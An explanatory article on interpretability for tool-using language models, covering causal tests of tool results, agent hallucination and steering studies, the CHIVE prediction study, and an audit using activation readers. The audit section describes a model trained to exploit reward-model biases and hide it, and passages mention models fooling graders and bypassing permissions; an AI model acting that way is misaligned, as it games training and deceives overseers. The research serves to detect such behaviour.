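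With good logs, this arrangement can be easier to inspect than a single network that does everything. If one network read all 10,000 reviews and wrote "640", researchers would have to work out from its activations whether it had judged each review or estimated the total from a general impression. The program instead produces a written label for each review, which anyone can check. But each label still comes from a network, and explaining why the called model gave it requires that model's activations, or a way to reproduce them from the same weights and text.

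Without logs, there is much less to study. Suppose the software saved only the program and its output, and the model that the program called was closed. The company could run the program again, but the reviews might have changed, the provider might have updated the model, and random sampling could change some of the labels. If the second run printed 612, the company would know that the count is unstable, but not which reviews made up the original 640. Privacy rules can also be a reason to delete the logs, particularly when a developer used a program to keep personal data away from the model.

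## How can an outcome be traced to the model, the program or the tool?

Logs can record every request and result in a run, but they don't show what caused what. A log with the request `pow(7, 222, 1000)`, the result 49 and the answer 049 doesn't show whether the model used the result. To find out, a researcher has to change something in the run and see whether the answer changes.

### A chain with a bypass

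A run with one tool call is a chain of causes:

context → activations → request → execution → result → activations → answer

A researcher can change one item, let everything after it run as usual, and check what happens to the answer. Changing the question tests every step, but replacing the result tests only the steps after it.

The model can also answer the question without using the program or the tool's result, because the question is still in the context when it writes its answer. This is how Claude Opus 4.6 could report 491 after a rigged tool returned 492.

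An attribution graph for the answer covers only part of the chain. It relies on gradients, which pass only through operations inside the network, so the "49" in the tool result is a fixed input to the graph, like the user's question.

A small formula shows what is missing. Let S(c, o) be the network's score for 343 minus its score for 049 when the request contains the exponent c and the tool result is o. If someone edits the exponent in the request from 222 to 223 and runs the code, the tool returns 343. The total change in S is

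S(223, 343) − S(222, 49) = [S(223, 49) − S(222, 49)] + [S(223, 343) − S(223, 49)]

The first bracket is the effect of the edited request as text, with the old result still in place. The second is the effect of the new result. A graph can help estimate both because they are effects of tokens on the network's output. But the graph has no path from 223 to 343, because the interpreter computed that step, so the researcher has to run the code to get 343.

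### One request, several tests

The most direct test is to change the number the tool returns. Suppose the software replaces 49 with 249. If the model answers 249, the tool result determined the answer. If the model still answers 049, the number came from somewhere else. Replacing 49 with 50 would be a weaker test, because every power of 7 is odd and a network could reject 50 for that reason without having computed an answer. But 7 to the power 10 ends in 249, which has the same last two digits as the correct answer, so only a network that had computed all three digits could detect the error.

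Changing the exponent in the question to 223 tests the whole chain from question to answer. The model should write `pow(7, 223, 1000)`, the tool should return 343, and the answer should be 343. This would show that the answer depends on the question, but not whether the model used the tool's result, since it would also get 343 by doing the calculation itself. To find out, the researcher can ask about 223 but have the tool return 49. If the model then answers 343, it must have worked that out without the tool.

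The new exponent can also expose a faulty program. Suppose the model had written `pow(7, 222, 100)`, which keeps only the last two digits. This program also returns the correct answer, 49, but with 223 as the exponent it returns 43 instead of 343.

Activation patching tests how the network arrives at the program. If activations copied from a run with the exponent 223 don't change the 222 in the request, the model may be getting the exponent from the question, where the original activations are still in place. The computation at later tokens can also use the patched activations, so the patch might change the answer directly as well as through the program. Having the tool return 49 whatever the request contains would show whether the patch has this direct effect.

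| Change to the run | Outcome | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return 249 instead of 49 | The answer becomes 249 | The tool result reached the answer | Whether the network also had 049 |
| Return 249 instead of 49 | The answer stays 049 | The model can produce 049 despite the tool | Whether the network had 049 before the call or worked it out afterwards |
| Ask about 223 and run the tool | The answer becomes 343 | The answer depends on the question | Whether it came from the tool or the network |
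| Ask about 223 but return 49 | The answer is 343 | The model can get 343 without the tool | Whether it relies on this when the tool is right |
| Copy in activations from a run about 223 | The request changes to 223 | These activations can set the exponent | Whether other positions carry it too |
| Copy in activations from a run about 223 | The request still contains 222 | These activations are not enough to change the program | Where the model gets the exponent |
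| Run the same request on another interpreter | It returns 49 again | The tool probably worked correctly | Whether the request was the right one |

An error can also have more than one cause. Suppose a faulty tool returned 249, and the model reported it although its network had computed the correct answer, 049. Small models often behaved this way in Varlamov and colleagues' tests with rigged tools. Repairing the tool would have prevented the error, and so would making the model report its own answer. The error required both the faulty tool and the model's reliance on it, so no experiment will identify either as the only cause.

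### When a run cannot be repeated

These tests are easy with `pow` because it always returns the same value for the same inputs and changes nothing else. Many other tools depend on live data, such as search results or prices on a shop's website.

Saved results solve part of this problem. If a researcher replaces only the tool result, the software can reuse everything logged before that point. But if a patch makes the model write a new request, the log contains no result for it. The researcher can still compute the result of a call such as `pow(7, 223, 1000)`, but can't find out what a search engine would have returned last month for a query that nobody sent.

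A single changed answer may also be due to chance, so researchers have to compare rates over many runs. If an answer appears in half of 30 runs, the standard error of that rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 13 points. Detecting a small effect therefore takes hundreds of runs, each with its own tool calls.

Programs with side effects are harder still. If a program sends an email, running it again sends a second one. If it deletes a file, the next run may fail. Researchers can rerun the program in a copy of the environment, but the copy has to include everything the program could read or change.

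### Failures that develop over a whole run

A run with fifty tool calls repeats the chain fifty times, and each result is added to the context for the next request. In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) argue that current methods are poorly suited to such runs because researchers developed them to explain single tokens. They distinguish surface-level failures, such as a missing bracket in a command, from trajectory-level failures, in which every action is well formed but the plan is wrong. In one example, a user wants a footballer's World Cup statistics from espn.com, but the model searches Google and ends up on Wikipedia.

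They identify three assumptions that tend to fail in these cases. The first is that a few components or token positions are responsible for the behaviour. The second is that researchers can compare two nearly identical runs, which activation patching requires. But after one different action, an agent sees a different page and the runs have little in common. The third is that everything relevant happens inside the network, but the same internal computation may succeed on a website one day and fail after the site is updated. A wrong decision can also go unnoticed for many steps, so the cause of a failure may come well before the step where the run visibly failed.

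The evidence comes from a web agent built on Qwen2.5-7B. At each step, the model received a list of the actions possible on the current page, and an action counted as hallucinated if it wasn't on the list. Of 2,071 actions in 300 tasks on live websites, 32.6% were hallucinated. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a car dealer, the model tried to type into a search box that didn't exist, although it could have clicked a "Shop" link.

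Aghzal and colleagues first looked for components that cause these errors. They amplified individual layers and added noise to individual attention heads while the model was choosing valid actions. This produced invalid actions, but they were mostly strings of nonsense, unlike the plausible search boxes the model normally invented. Changing several components at once worked little better. The best combination corrected 8.9% of hallucinated actions and made 2.4% of valid ones invalid. Because valid actions were twice as common, that would mean about 60 corrections and just over 30 new errors across the dataset. Another combination would have corrected about 40 actions and made about 300 invalid.

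Patching showed that the list of actions influenced the hallucinations, but not which property of the list mattered. Aghzal and colleagues also tried to build matched pairs of runs by removing the valid action that the model had chosen, but this produced a hallucination in only 38% of cases. In the rest, according to the project's website, the model chose another valid action. The pages that followed were soon too different to compare.

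Other results from the same study are more encouraging for existing methods. A linear probe predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.80 before the model began writing its action. Steering along a probe's direction at one layer, as the model began to name the page element, corrected 85% of hallucinated actions and spoiled 7% of valid ones. When the researchers changed the list from JSON, a data format, to numbered lines, steering still corrected 58% of hallucinated actions, though they take the drop as a sign that the direction is tied to the format.

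The probe could have reached 0.80 even if the model had not committed to an action in advance. Some pages probably lead to more hallucinations than others, and a probe could learn to recognise them. The signal at the start of the element's name was strong even in the earliest layer, where the activations mostly reflect nearby text, so the probe may have been detecting that the model had just written TYPE instead of CLICK.

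The case study also doesn't quite test the claim about whole runs, because it scores each action against the list for that page and never traces an early mistake to a later failure. It doesn't test the assumption that everything relevant happens inside the network either, and that assumption matters most for delegated computation. Aghzal and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one model on one kind of task and that other methods might do better.

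### A different call is not always a better one

Steering can change whether a model calls a tool and which one it calls, but the new decision may still be wrong. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) examines what models decide after steering. In its main benchmark, a model chooses among four options before any tool runs: calling a tool, asking the user for missing information, answering directly or declining.

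They grouped each model's errors by the correct action and the one it chose. One group, for example, contains tool calls where the model should have declined. A probe on the activations detected likely errors of each type, and when it did, the software added a steering vector for that type. The probe sometimes flagged decisions that were already correct, and these were steered too. To count the effects, let A be the errors that moved to the correct action, O the errors that moved to a different wrong action, and B the correct decisions that steering spoiled. Then

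net gain = A − B

target-hit rate = A / (A + O)

With Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, steering reached 200 errors. It changed 107 to the correct action and 46 to another wrong one, and left 47 unchanged. It also reached 93 correct decisions and spoiled 52 of them, for a net gain of 55. The target-hit rate was about 70%. A random vector of the same strength gained only 14, so the direction mattered. But steering was slightly more likely to spoil a correct decision it reached than to leave it alone.

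To illustrate the problem, Li and Li describe a model that switches from searching for flights to asking the user a question. The switch is correct if the user hasn't said where they are flying from. If no available tool can answer the request, the switch replaces one error with another, because the model should decline. If the user has already given all the necessary details, the switch replaces a correct decision with an error.

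They then ran stricter tests on three further models, with the criteria fixed in advance. Only Qwen3-8B passed. Steering corrected 38 of its 87 errors and changed 14 to another wrong action. It spoiled none of the six correct decisions it was applied to, but with so few cases the true rate of damage could be as high as 39%. The other two models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 9B, had target-hit rates of 58% and 63%, but with too few cases to rule out a rate below the required 50%. For Qwen3-8B, a simpler method that changed the scores of the four options without touching the activations corrected 37 errors, so access to the activations made little difference to the number of corrections.

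Li and Li scored only the choice among the four options, so even a pass doesn't mean that steering repaired the run. If steering made a model call the interpreter instead of guessing, it would count as a success even if the model then wrote `pow(7, 223, 1000)` when the exponent in the question was 222. To test whether steering repaired the run, researchers would have to execute the request, return the result to the model and check the final answer.

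### Can reading activations replace the experiment?

Experiments like these take many runs, so it would help if researchers could predict the outcome by reading the activations. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can. The researchers built CHIVE, a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses and edits the prompt to test possible causes.

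Gemma 3 27B explained code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 11, but 26 of 30 responses gave the range as 2 to 9. After the parameters were renamed `a` and `b`, only one of 30 responses contained this mistake, so the original names were misleading the model.

CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 flags unexpected behaviour. An agent then tries around 10 to 15 edits, sampling 30 new responses each time, and a separate judge rates how well the experiments support the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues don't treat the explanations as ground truth, because a language model wrote them. They score only claims that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points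 and as false if it moved by at most 15. The standard error is at most about 13 points, so these thresholds leave a reasonable margin for chance. The false claims are also plausible, because they concern edits the agent chose to try.

The main test had 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In three other versions, the predictor could also use a tool up to five times to read Gemma's activations. The tool was an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder with a written label for each feature. The table gives the AUROC for three predictors.

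| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini much worse. Karvonen and colleagues found no improvement when they varied the number of tool calls or had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight. They got the same result for Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and for all 4,433 claims about Gemma, including the vague or unreliable ones they otherwise filtered out.

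Their main explanation is that the tools' outputs describe what is present but rarely how one thing affects another. The outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but the transcript already showed both. The natural language autoencoder's outputs explicitly stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims. At least one weaker clue appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these clues to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUROC by just 0.001.

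The tools affected the predictor's answers. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus became more inclined to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The tool sometimes gave useful information. For example, Gemma had misread an expression in some decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, and the tool's descriptions suggested a memorised association that didn't depend on the surrounding code. Opus then correctly predicted that Gemma would make the same mistake when given the expression alone.

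In a case involving tool use, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, without naming a channel. Gemma wrote a tool call for the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default value for a different tool, and changing the default stopped the behaviour. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that the default didn't matter. It had been slightly more likely to give the right answer without the descriptions.

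### What CHIVE tested and what it left out

Most of the data did not involve tools. Ordinary conversations with chatbots made up 91.3% of the prompts, two datasets for training models to call tools made up 6.2%, and a dataset of conversations with system prompts made up 2.5%. Karvonen and colleagues don't report how many of the scored claims came from each source. Each prompt ended with a user message, and CHIVE analyzed the model's next response. That response could contain a tool call, but CHIVE didn't execute the call and follow what the model did with the result. The study therefore provides more evidence about how a context leads to a tool call than about how a tool's result leads to an answer.

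The predictors could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because an intervention would come close to running the experiment whose outcome the predictor was supposed to guess. The findings therefore don't count against interventions such as returning 249 instead of 49. The study also didn't test attribution graphs. Activations alone may not contain enough information about causes, or current tools may fail to extract it. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

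In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims from these tools are only suggestive until an experiment confirms them. This matters for Anthropic's system cards, which often rely on similar tools. The tools might work better on a model that writes code to fool a grader, which may represent what it is doing more clearly than models did in CHIVE, where most behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. But Karvonen and colleagues don't find it encouraging that the tools failed on simple cases, where researchers could check the answers. System cards also often make claims about what a model believed rather than predict the effect of an edit, but such claims usually imply something about causes. For example, the claim that a model saw bypassing its permissions as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed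 them otherwise.

They point out that system cards rarely compare a tool's findings with what a careful reader could conclude from the transcript. Their own test included the case of 491 and 492. They described the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, both trained before the explanation was published, and asked for five possible causes. In all ten attempts, each model's first guess was that the network had computed the answer itself. This suggests that the explanation wasn't hard to come up with, though it still needed evidence, which the attribution graph helps provide.

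Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results to train models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The trained models did about as well as Opus reading the same transcripts. To test whether a model had an advantage in predicting itself, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The training seems to have taught them general patterns in a model's behaviour, with no sign that they used private access to their own activations.

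### A task where reading activations helped

Natural language autoencoders did better when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to audit a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had given a hidden motive. Those researchers first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's responses during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

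An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover why the model behaved this way. The agent could succeed without seeing the training data if it had a natural language autoencoder. In a typical successful audit, it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned known biases in reward models. The autoencoder also helped when the agent could search all the training data. It didn't help when the agent could search only the collection containing the invented documents, because the agent usually found them right away. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any of these settings.

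Two features of the audit may have favoured natural language autoencoders. First, the model that writes the descriptions started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had also learned about the Oxford study. Some descriptions may have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activation. Second, the researchers changed an earlier grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. They thought the old rubric undervalued such evidence, but the change makes the comparison with other tools less clear. The choice of layer also mattered, as autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models in general.

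A tool that names concepts can solve the problem in the audit without being much use for the one in CHIVE. In the audit, the agent needed to find a concept that was missing from the conversation, and a reference to reward models stands out when the user has only asked for an omelette. In CHIVE, the cause was already somewhere in the prompt, and the predictor had to work out whether changing it would matter. Karvonen and colleagues give a similar explanation for why these tools succeed on models with implanted behaviours.

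Questions about delegated computation can be of either kind. Before the interpreter returns 49, the number 049 appears nowhere in the context, so finding it in the activations would be informative, as finding reward models was in the audit. Once the tool has returned 49, a description that mentions the number could refer to the tool's result or the network's own. A researcher could better find out which one the answer depends on by changing the tool's result to 249 and seeing what the model writes.
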